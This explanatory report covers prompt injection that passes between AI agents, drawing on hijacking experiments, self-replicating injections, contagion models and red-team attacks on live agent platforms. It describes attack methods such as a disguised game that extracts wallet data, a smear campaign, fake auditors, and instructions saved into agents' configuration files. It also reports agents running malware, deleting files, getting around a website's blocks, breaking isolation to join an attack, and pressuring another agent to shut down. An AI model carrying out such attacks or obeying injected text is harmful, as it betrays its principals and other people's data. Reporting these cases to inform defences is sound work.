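The twofold difference has shrunk to a single model. Nearly all the models fail, so counting them can't show much of a difference, and the rates for individual prompts are more useful. The most dangerous prompt succeeded on every model when another agent delivered it, and in 85.2% of cases across all three routes. That implies an average of about 78% for the other two routes. Models do seem to comply more readily with another agent, but the difference is much smaller than the popular figures suggest.

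The earlier comparison was also uneven because the two tests gave the agents different instructions. In the direct test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave the agent a document's text and asked it to judge whether any of it was malicious before acting, which encourages suspicion. In the test with two agents, they told the receiving agent that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which encourages obedience. Both sets of instructions asked the agent to work "securely", but this evidently was not enough, and some models ran the malware even after identifying it as malicious.

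In those tests the receiving agent could run any command on the computer. Lupinacci and colleagues then gave three models a much narrower tool, which did little more than check whether a network address responded. The malicious instruction still worked on all three models when it came directly or in a document, but it failed on all three when it came from another agent, supposedly the most dangerous route. It failed because the receiving agent picked out the address it needed and dropped the rest.

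The protection failed with a tool that had more options, some of which could start other programs. All three models carried out the attack with this tool when another agent asked them to. The sample is small, but the result suggests that what a tool can do matters more than whether its name sounds harmless. Lupinacci and colleagues summarise the underlying mistake as "capability implies permission", meaning that the agents acted because they had the means to.

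### Instructions that cross between protocols

In October 2026, the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin described similar chains in deployed software. They pass through MCP, which connects an agent to tools and data, and protocols such as A2A, which connect agents to each other. An attacker's instruction enters through one protocol, an agent passes it on as ordinary work, and it reaches capabilities available only through another protocol. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

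Antipov gives details of two flaws, with severity scores on the standard scale, which runs to 10:

- Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases, could follow a redirection to an internal or arbitrary outside address. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, scored 8, and Google fixed it in version 1.5.0.
- Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP let an attacker insert data into a database query. This flaw, CVE-2026-97228, scored 2.7.

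The iXBT news article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* adds that Google's fix restricts which addresses the tool can contact and that Rapid7 fixed its flaw in September. It also links Mohiuddin's demonstrations to systems connected with JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government.

The scores measure the two software flaws, not the danger of one agent trusting another. A server that follows redirects without checking the address, or builds a query from unchecked input, would be unsafe even with no language model involved. The agents add a way in, because an outsider who could never contact the internal server can get a trusted agent to do so. The fixes close off what the attacker could reach in these two products, but an agent may still forward the next planted instruction to a different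 tool. Neither news report gives a success rate for the chains, so Mohiuddin's work is better evidence that such paths exist than that they are easy to use.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since attacker-controlled text still has to influence a model. That leaves open whether the other agents add anything, which Yang and colleagues suggest testing by removing the interaction between the agents and seeing whether the attack still works. If it works just as well, it exploits an ordinary weakness that the interaction did not create.

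By that test, the evidence is mixed. The latest figures from Lupinacci and colleagues support Vervier, because 17 of their 18 models followed the direct instruction anyway. Triedman and colleagues found the opposite with three injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs in the set-ups where they tried them. But those templates used different text from the hijacking attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interaction. The hijacking attack could be an unusually well-designed prompt injection and still need several agents to succeed.

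For a firm choosing defences, where it checks for injected instructions matters more than what the attack is called. Screening outside text for these instructions helps under either description, if the screen catches them. Once one agent has rewritten an instruction as a routine request, a second screen between the agents may find nothing suspicious.

### Checking the sender or the origin

Identity checks fail in the purchasing example because the purchasing agent did send the request. A list of trusted internal agents fails for the same reason, as does a rule that lets the payments agent accept any request from a peer with the right role. These checks are still worth having because they stop an outsider who pretends to be the purchasing agent, but they don't establish who wanted the payment or whether that party had the right to ask for it.

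The question gets harder with every handoff between agents. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) asks "whose token is it?" when a request finally reaches the database or the bank. An access token is a digital pass that lets software into other systems. If the token belongs to the last agent in the chain, the bank sees an authorised agent and learns nothing about the supplier whose message started the process.

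A better check would tie the payment to something the supplier cannot create, such as a purchase order that an employee approved. The payments agent, or preferably ordinary software in front of it, would compare the supplier, goods and amount with that order and refuse any payment without a matching order. Antipov similarly recommends that agents in general treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorisation for sensitive actions. Permission limits and rules about where information may flow can enforce this without relying on a model's judgement.

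Checking a request's origin can also fail. If the firm approved the order and the compromised sales agent changed only the bank account on the invoice, the request has a legitimate origin, but the money still goes to the attacker.

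## How far does a compromise spread?

If the payments agent pays a false invoice and then returns to its ordinary work, the firm has lost money but the attack is over. The compromise spreads only if the payments agent also passes the attacker's influence to another agent, which then passes it on in turn. This contagion is harder to achieve than a single theft.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared two kinds of injected text in a chain of agents, each passing its work to the next. One had the first agent give the second an instruction. The other also had every agent copy the injected text. When the agents saw only part of the conversation, the text without this copying step had difficulty getting past the second agent, while the self-copying text could spread further down the chain.

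An attack can also spread without doing its intended harm. In some runs in *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), agents kept sending each other a doctored image but mostly stopped producing the exact harmful output the researchers had designed it to cause. Many more agents can therefore carry an attacker's content than act on it.

### Copying, persuasion and saved files

An agent can pass on an attack just by copying text. For example, it may quote an attacker's email in its reply, or a shared memory may store every message word for word. The next agent then reads the attacker's instruction, even though no agent has adopted the attacker's aim.

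In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to attack its other models, discovered them on 27 June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given GPT-Red the extra goal of making its target repeat the injection somewhere public. In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email that contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant's reply carried the instruction to the recipient. In another, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. These attacks worked on research versions of the small model GPT-5.4-mini. A longer attack, which led the target through a series of messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, worked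 on the larger GPT-5.5.

All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI has no sign of a real incident. Its examples also stop after one agent has copied the injection, so they don't show that a recipient's agent would follow it and copy it again. Lee and Tiwari had already demonstrated self-copying injections on GPT-4o in 2024, although Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding because the type of attack was new. OpenAI's finding is new in that an automated attacker found these injections in much more recent models. OpenAI now includes self-copying among GPT-Red's training goals so that future models are exposed to such attacks during training.

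A compromise spreads less exactly by persuasion than by copying. One agent convinces another to adopt a goal, and the second agent then argues for it in its own words. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mind virus" for a goal or idea that makes the agents that adopt it spread it. Each agent can refuse the message, misunderstand it or tone it down. But a filter that looks for repeated text would probably miss the message, because the wording keeps changing.

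Saved files can keep either kind of attack going after a session ends and the agent loses its context, the text its model reads. In a later session, the purchasing agent could pass the attacker's instruction to suppliers that have never dealt with the compromised sales agent.

### When does an outbreak die out?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R. For AI agents, R is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Suppose a compromised agent contacts five peers, and each vulnerable peer is compromised with probability 0.6 and then does the same. If all the agents in the network are vulnerable, R is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so one compromised agent leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. An outbreak grows if R is above 1, until it runs short of agents to compromise, and dies out if R is below 1.

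Now suppose that a share *g* of the agents are guarded and never succumb:

R = 5 × 0.6 × (1 − *g*) = 3(1 − *g*)

R falls below 1 when *g* exceeds two-thirds, or 67%. If guarded agents succumb with probability 0.05, and then transmit as readily as the others, the formula becomes:

R = 5 × [0.6(1 − *g*) + 0.05*g*] = 3 − 2.75*g*

The threshold rises to about 73%. The table shows how it changes if each compromised agent has half as many contacts.

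| Contacts per compromised agent | R with no guarded agents | Guarded share needed if they never succumb | Guarded share needed if 5% succumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 67% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 36% |

Halving the contacts halves R, and in this example it also halves the share of agents that need strict protections. With fewer than about 1.7 contacts per agent, the outbreak would die out even with no agents guarded. A firm that cannot improve its suppliers' agents can still limit how many others its own agents contact.

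Even when enough agents are guarded to bring R below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. With five contacts and 75% of agents guarded, R is about 0.94 and the average outbreak reaches 16 agents. With 80% guarded, it reaches five. Each guarded agent is unlikely to be compromised, but in this case there are enough of them to make up a quarter of the newly compromised agents.

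The model assumes random mixing, in which every agent is equally likely to contact any other, but real agents have regular partners. If firms with weak security mostly deal with one another, four of a vulnerable agent's five contacts might also be vulnerable. R within that group would then be at least 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, even if 90% of the whole network were guarded.

The spread model also assumes that each contact succeeds or fails independently. But many agents run on the same language model, and a text that works on one of them will probably work on most of the others. An average probability of 0.6 could therefore describe a message that nearly always works on one popular language model and nearly always fails on another. The outcome would then depend on which language model the attacker's first few contacts use.

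### Two demonstrations from 2024

Gu and colleagues used a similar model but let agents recover. In their simulation, each agent kept an album of recent images, and agents chatted in random pairs. In every round, one agent in each pair chose an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other agent answered and stored the image. Gu and colleagues optimised one image so that agents would nearly always choose it and both partners would then produce harmful text. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the optimised image out of its album.

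If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, it changes over time as follows:

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

Here β is the probability that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a partner that lacks it, and γ is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round. β is divided by two because only half of the agents send images in each round. The outbreak dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Early in an outbreak, the reproduction number R is β/(2γ), so the threshold is R = 1, as in the simpler model. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, for example, R is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the image.

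The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two early models that read images as well as text. In the main tests with 256 LLaVA agents, the image started with one agent, and by round 24 at least about 98% were producing the harmful text. Ordinary prompt injections, in text or in an image, infected no agents. The attack also worked in a group split evenly between the two models, after Gu and colleagues optimised the image for both.

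Faster recovery slowed the attack but didn't stop it. When each album held only two images instead of ten, the share of agents producing harmful text in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%, depending on the version of the image. The share still reached 90% by about round 23.

Gu and colleagues are best known for a simulation of a million agents. They describe it in places as starting from a single agent, but to reduce computation they put the image into 1,024 albums at the start. According to their equation, starting from one agent would have added at least 14 rounds to the roughly 30 that the spread took. Their conclusion about exponential growth still holds, but the simulation didn't demonstrate it starting from a single agent among a million.

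Lee and Tiwari showed that text could spread in a similar way. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The attack had compromised every agent by turn 4.7 on average in the town of 10 and by about turn 11 in the town of 50. This growth is exponential. The number of compromised agents multiplies each turn, so a town five times as large needs only a few more turns. Lee and Tiwari instead take the result as a sign that the attack becomes more efficient in larger groups.

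Whether the outbreak lasted depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. When the malicious text didn't try to manipulate that rating, GPT-4o gave it an average of 1.94 out of 10, and the outbreak died out after three turns. A version that also manipulated the rating scored 10 and spread throughout the town. In the failed outbreak, the agents forgot the malicious text, which counts as recovery in the equation.

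In separate tests on lines of agents, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the attack on less often than the more capable GPT-4o, but this didn't make it safer. When the attack failed on GPT-4o, it was mostly because the model ignored it (66% of failures with self-copying text, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). GPT-3.5 Turbo more often tried to comply but made a mistake, such as copying the text incompletely. A more capable agent may be harder to compromise but better at compromising others, whereas in the simple model of spread, all compromised agents transmit equally well.

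Developers have since trained their models against such attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could succeed in 84% of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red's attacks to train newer models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one such attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. On several tests with injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, the newest model's accuracy was above 97%.

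These are OpenAI's own figures, mostly for attacks it already knew about, and none measures spread between agents. Still, they suggest how much the number of contacts matters. If 3% of messages compromised the receiver, an agent that sent one message to each of five peers would have an R of 0.15, but one that wrote to 40 peers would have an R of 1.2. Automation may increase the number of messages agents send, even as training lowers the probability that each one compromises its receiver.

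### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether one agent could persuade others to abandon their work. Six agents shared a programming project, and one of them had instructions to spread an ideology. That agent could only send messages, while the other five could also run commands and edit files. The ideologies were concern for the welfare of whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over humans. Another language model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly rewrote the starting instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread the ideology best.

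At the end of each run, the software warned the agents that it would erase their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as compromised only if its file clearly advocated the ideology. This strict measure can miss compromised agents. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, never recorded the AI welfare message in its memory, apparently because it handled the memory tools poorly.

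The harmless ideologies spread among agents on nearly every model. AI dominance spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one Haiku team, agents began writing software to translate whale calls. In a Gemini team, agents stopped their assigned work, changed the project's code to carry the message and discussed how to deal with colleagues who had not joined. Serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials with the AI dominance message, an agent sent a command to an internal service of the cloud provider that hosted the test.

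In this set-up, the original agent could message all five of the others directly, and it did much of the converting itself. A total of five converts could therefore mean that it converted each of them directly, without any contagion. The researchers did see newly converted agents recruiting others, but the total doesn't show how often that happened.

### A chain of agents that forget

A second experiment measured contagion more directly. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context. If the second agent's files contained the message and instructions to spread it, that agent started a new session and met a new partner. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and recorded the share that succeeded. If that share is *p*, an outbreak grows when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which again means that R exceeds 1.

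Ideologies survived up to ten steps, but many changed. A message about American dominance turned into advice about the type of computer the agents ran on. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only a vague promise that agents would take each other seriously. The altered messages spread as well as before, so an attack could keep spreading after it had stopped serving the attacker's purpose. Versions that required each agent to copy the text exactly changed less.

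Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried messages that asked for a specific action:

- creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency
- secretly changing how the agent's programming tools labelled files
- deleting files from a user's home folder
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four spread among agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate dropped slightly at the second step, then stayed roughly constant. Fewer agents ran the installation script exactly as told, because some inspected it first.

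These results complicate the finding that harmful content spreads less well. Haiku rejected every openly hostile ideology, but it relayed a request to delete someone's files when the message described this as tidying up. It still rejected a message designed to steal secrets, even after repeated attempts to improve it. Models seem to resist content that looks harmful, so an attacker has a better chance if the message gives a plausible excuse for the harmful request.

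Resistance also varied between models in ways that capability doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages. Even when the researchers put the instructions in its configuration file, it removed them and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its configuration file was blank. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Haiku. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that passes one test is immune to other messages or in other settings. The researchers all belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and an Anthropic model did best, so an independent replication would be useful, and the code is public.

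Agents without a task or a defined role were easier to compromise. Agents with work to do were less likely to spread the message, mainly because the work distracted them from passing it on. They were also more suspicious when the software presented the conversation as part of a social network. A short, explicit warning stopped nearly all spread.

### The configuration file

Each agent in the chain had a configuration file called SOUL.md, modelled on the one in OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. The software inserted this file into the agent's basic instructions at the start of every session, and the agent could edit it. Most compromised agents saved the attacker's message there, but some put it in an ordinary file.

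| Where the sender's message was stored | Share of compromised agents | Next agent compromised | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file, placed by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Configuration file, saved by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file, saved by the agent | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that stored the message in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session and never tried to spread it. If each agent had five contacts, R would be 2.75 if they stored the message in the configuration file (5 × 0.55) and 0.85 if they stored it in another file (5 × 0.17). At these rates, the storage location alone could determine whether an outbreak grows.

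The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The agents chose where to save the message, and those that kept it out of their configuration file may have been less susceptible to it from the start. A proper test would assign the location at random. But the explanation is plausible, since a model reads its basic instructions every time and opens other files only when they seem relevant. It also suggests the simple precaution of stopping agents from editing the file that defines their instructions.

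### The shape of the network

In the coding experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a network in which the original agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the message, usually because the intermediate agent failed to pass it on. But the researchers had developed their messages in the fully connected team, so the messages may have been poorly suited to passing through an intermediary. To isolate the effect of the network, they would have to develop messages separately for each network.

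Lee and Tiwari also found that their self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when all agents shared all of it. An agent that ignored the attack stopped it from spreading further when histories were partial, but the attack could bypass that agent when the full history was shared.

An attack is less likely to reach agents that are more handoffs away, because it can fail at each handoff. At the 55% success rate from the chain experiment, an attack on a single path would get through two handoffs 30% of the time and four handoffs 9% of the time. Extra handoffs protect a firm only if the attack has no shorter path. If the purchasing agent and the payments agent read the same order file, an attacker could bypass any agents the firm placed between them.

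An agent with many partners affects the spread more than the average suggests. Suppose a purchasing agent deals with nine suppliers whose agents are all vulnerable and never deal with each other. If the purchasing agent is also vulnerable, one compromised supplier leads on average to 0.6 × 8 × 0.6 = 2.9 more. If it is guarded and is compromised with probability 0.05, the average falls to 0.24. Guarding one agent in ten has this effect because every path between suppliers runs through that agent, whereas random mixing would require guarding 67%. Its position also makes it the best target, because an attacker who compromises it can expect to reach about five of the other eight suppliers.

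A compromise may spread less easily through large open networks than their size suggests. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and tried but failed to develop messages that would spread through posts. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and agents that did repeat a message weakened it. The only moderate success came on Gemini 3 Flash, with a version that relied partly on conventional malware to overwrite the agents' configuration files.

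### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited threat". Developing a message that spreads between agents takes considerable effort and may not succeed, and the result often works on only some models. An attacker may also not need contagion. Agents on a programming project often share a computer, so compromising one already gives access to the machine. On a social network where any post can reach any agent, publishing thousands of posts may be easier than persuading agents to repeat one.

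The conclusion fits the researchers' evidence, but the experiments were artificial in ways that could bias it in either direction. The messages spread more easily because most agents in the chain had nothing else to do, the software introduced them to each other, and they could rewrite their own instructions. But the researchers used a basic search method and no established techniques for overcoming a model's safety training, so a skilled attacker might do better.

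The argument that attackers don't need contagion is weakest for a company with specialised agents. An outsider may be able to write to the purchasing agent but not to the payments agent, and so could reach the payments agent only through other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this to become more common. They also point out that a widespread compromise would be hard to remove, because agents that staff had cleaned could catch it again from the rest. The company might have to reset most of its agents at once.

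## What happened on live agent platforms?

Most agents in the contagion experiments started with empty memories and interacted with strangers. On a live platform, agents run for weeks, remember earlier conversations and have work to do for their principals. An attacker's message has to compete with that activity for the agents' attention, but the agents are also used to helping each other.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live agent platform, made to find its weaknesses. The platform had more than 100 active agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models. Each agent acted for a human principal, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, scheduled meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. The platform was internal to Microsoft and isolated from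 other systems, but its agents had built up weeks of conversations and relationships by the time of the tests.

The platform already had some safeguards. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited how much they could use their tools. These measures are suited to controlling spam on a forum, and they are much less strict than a guarded agent's protections.

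### Four attacks on Microsoft's platform

In one attack, the attacker sent an agent a single direct message disguised as a game. To play, an agent had to send the attacker private data from its principal's wallet and pass the game on to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached the limits on their actions. The attack used more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. Microsoft Research says it spread because the agents readily followed instructions from peers and forwarded messages.

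This chain held up better than those in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where the 55% success rate implies that six agents in a row would comply only about 3% of the time. But Microsoft Research describes one run and gives no count of failed attempts, so six out of six may be its best result. The rules of the game also had each agent choose just one successor, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1, and the message went round the same agents instead of multiplying. In the later article *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) put the number of agents reached at over 100, but the original report gives six.

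In another attack, a smear campaign, the attacker got one agent to write a post falsely accusing a second agent of suspicious behavior, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and the accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments. Other agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

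The platform's safeguards did little to stop this. With a half-hour delay between comments, 108 comments would take more than two days, so either the thread ran for that long or the delay applied only to posts. The voting system may have helped the attacker. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes, and agents with low scores could lose their tools.

It is hard to tell how much the attacker contributed to the pile-on, because a false claim can spread among agents without an attacker, as it did in AI Village. Microsoft Research would have needed to compare the thread with one that had a similar accusation but no nudging.

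For the next attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names through the normal sign-up. Each agent wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that tried to verify the audit would be asking the attacker. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds, which might have made a person suspicious, but it replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with privately, a summary of each conversation, and the number and times of the messages.

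Another victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own basic instructions. This is potentially worse than the leak, because the text could influence everything the agent did afterwards. Messages saved in an agent's basic instructions also spread best in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether this victim later affected others.

In the last attack, the attacker used another agent as an intermediary. The target agent knew about its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker sent the intermediary one message, giving it the made-up job of helping the target settle in and reporting back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questions and never mentioned the attacker. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four kinds of information, and the intermediary passed them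 on.

The intermediary acted as a confused deputy, obtaining data rather than money for the attacker. Elsewhere on the platform, agents gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages. Some also forwarded false security alerts to their principals, so the attacker reached people without contacting them directly.

Each of these attacks required an agent to do what a stranger asked, and a test of a single agent could have found that weakness. Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of the attacks. That is true of the circulating message and the pile-on, which need several agents by definition. Microsoft Research doesn't report what happened when the attacker asked the target for the medical details directly. If the target would have answered a direct request, the intermediary only hid the attacker's identity.

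### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused to help the fake auditors. One objected that "a chorus is not a credential", meaning that agreement among strangers is weak evidence.

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Agents later refused attacks that had worked before, echoing the manifesto's language. According to Microsoft Research, new agents picked up these norms before encountering any of the attacks.

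If this account is right, good habits spread through the same posts and memories as the attacks. The shared wording supports the account, though agents on the same model might choose similar phrases independently. Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto, and agents may have refused partly because they remembered the earlier attacks.

Agents that readily spread warnings can also spread false ones. The smear campaign falsely warned that an agent was suspicious, and 42 agents joined the discussion. A platform whose agents pass on every alarm may resist intruders better, but its agents may also be easier to turn against an innocent member.

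### Why did the marketplace look safer?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Microsoft study with more reassuring results, simulated a market with agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for an order. The researchers then added manipulative text to some business descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection.

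Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 also resisted them well, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash except against the stronger prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

Huang and colleagues contrast Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune, with GPT-5, which had difficulties on the live platform. The two settings differed in almost every other respect as well as the network, so this contrast doesn't show that the network made the difference.

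| | Simulated marketplace | Live platform |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude, GPT, Gemini and open models, with separate results | GPT models only, with no breakdown by model |
| Location of the attacker's text | Business descriptions | Direct messages and forum posts |
| Attacker's aim | Winning a sale | Obtaining private data or damaging a reputation |
| Agent's job | Buying what the customer wanted at the lowest price | Taking part in a community on a principal's behalf |
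| Agent's history | None | Several weeks |

The choice of models is the biggest obstacle to the comparison. No Claude model was on the platform, so nobody knows whether Sonnet 4.5 would have passed on the wallet game. GPT-4o, which had already proved vulnerable in the marketplace, was on the platform. Some of the victims there may have been agents running on GPT-4o, although Huang and colleagues write that even GPT-5 struggled.

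The agents' jobs probably also mattered, as they did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. A customer's agent can ignore anything unrelated to its one purchase, but an agent that represents someone in a community has a reason to answer messages, join games and help newcomers.

The wording of the attack may matter more than the network. Huang and colleagues dropped the network and had two agents, both on GPT-5.1, bargain over coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 rounds without special tactics, every outcome was in that range. The researchers then used a language model to generate about 30,000 tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Many were absurd, such as citing an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee. When the buyer used these tactics, the seller sometimes sold at a loss.

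Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers tricks that work on people but leaves models vulnerable to tricks that few people would fall for. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but their result shows that a strong model can fail in a simple exchange with one other agent. The marketplace attacks were mostly familiar, so Sonnet 4.5's resistance to them may not extend to more unusual arguments.

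When customers' agents in the marketplace received several offers, they also strongly favoured the first to arrive. Every model chose it 60–100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. A compromised sales agent could exploit this by answering quickly, without sending any manipulative or suspicious messages.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom than Microsoft did. They ran six agents on OpenClaw and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them over two weeks and try to break them. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a different server.

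Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that lasted between sessions. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. But the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of what they did.

Most of the reported failures involved a person manipulating a single agent. For example, the agent Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its principal, and most of the emails had nothing to do with that researcher. But seven of the sixteen cases concern possible influence between agents, and they support different conclusions.

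The clearest harmful case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit, in its memory. The researcher later added special days on which agents should behave in certain ways, and Ash followed these rules. It tried to make Flux shut down by sending it a manipulative email, and it removed people from the server when the researcher asked it to enforce a list of bans.

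Ash also shared the constitution with other agents that asked about it, and explained how it worked, although nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's reach to a second agent, Jarvis. They don't report that Jarvis followed the document or that Flux shut down. The case therefore shows a compromised agent trying to influence others, but not that the others became compromised.

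More obvious attempts failed. One researcher tried to make an agent broadcast a disguised instruction to other agents, and hid similar instructions in an image. The agent recognised both as attacks and refused. Together with the constitution case, this fits the earlier finding that models resist content that looks harmful but may accept the same kind of control when it looks harmless. The support is loose because the paper doesn't identify the agent that refused, and it may have run on a different model from Ash.

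Other harm required no hostile content. A researcher asked Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which is a small amount for that period. On their own initiative, the agents also began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a task with no end date to check for new messages.

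After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's principal and reported an invented emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but its account was suspended. Shapira and colleagues count this as defamation within a community of agents, although the reactions they describe came from people.

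Agents sometimes influenced each other in useful ways. Doug had learned to download research papers and explained the method to Mira. The first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked automated visitors. Mira reported the problems, and Doug suggested another address that worked. But Doug's help included a way around the website's restrictions, and Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can pass on unsafe practices in the same way.

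Doug also helped Mira become more cautious. A researcher had asked both agents to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. When their principal reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the researcher was making the same requests of both and warned Mira, who promised to stop complying. The paper doesn't report a later test of that promise, and an agent's promise is weak evidence of what it will do. In the same paper, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding to people but kept responding.

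Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real principal and said that an impostor had taken over the principal's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they had checked by asking their principal through one of the accounts that the email said had been taken over. Each then took the other's agreement as further confirmation.

All the harmful influence in these cases came from agents on Kimi K2.5, and all the helpful influence came from agents on Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't establish that one model is safer, because the two groups had different servers and principals and faced different attacks. Doug and Mira were also far from secure, since they ran commands and disclosed files for people who were not their principal.

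### How far do these cases generalise?

Agents can also influence each other outside platforms built for conversation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The incident involved one developer's agents rather than a compromised outside agent interacting with securely built ones, but it shows that behaviour can spread among agents whose developer believes they are separate.

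None of these investigations shows how often an attack would succeed on another platform. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. In their study, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's principal before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't document every failed attempt. Microsoft Research writes that "many" agents complied with the fake auditors and that "a subset" resisted. One success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly with little effort, so a firm deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know how many attempts that success took.

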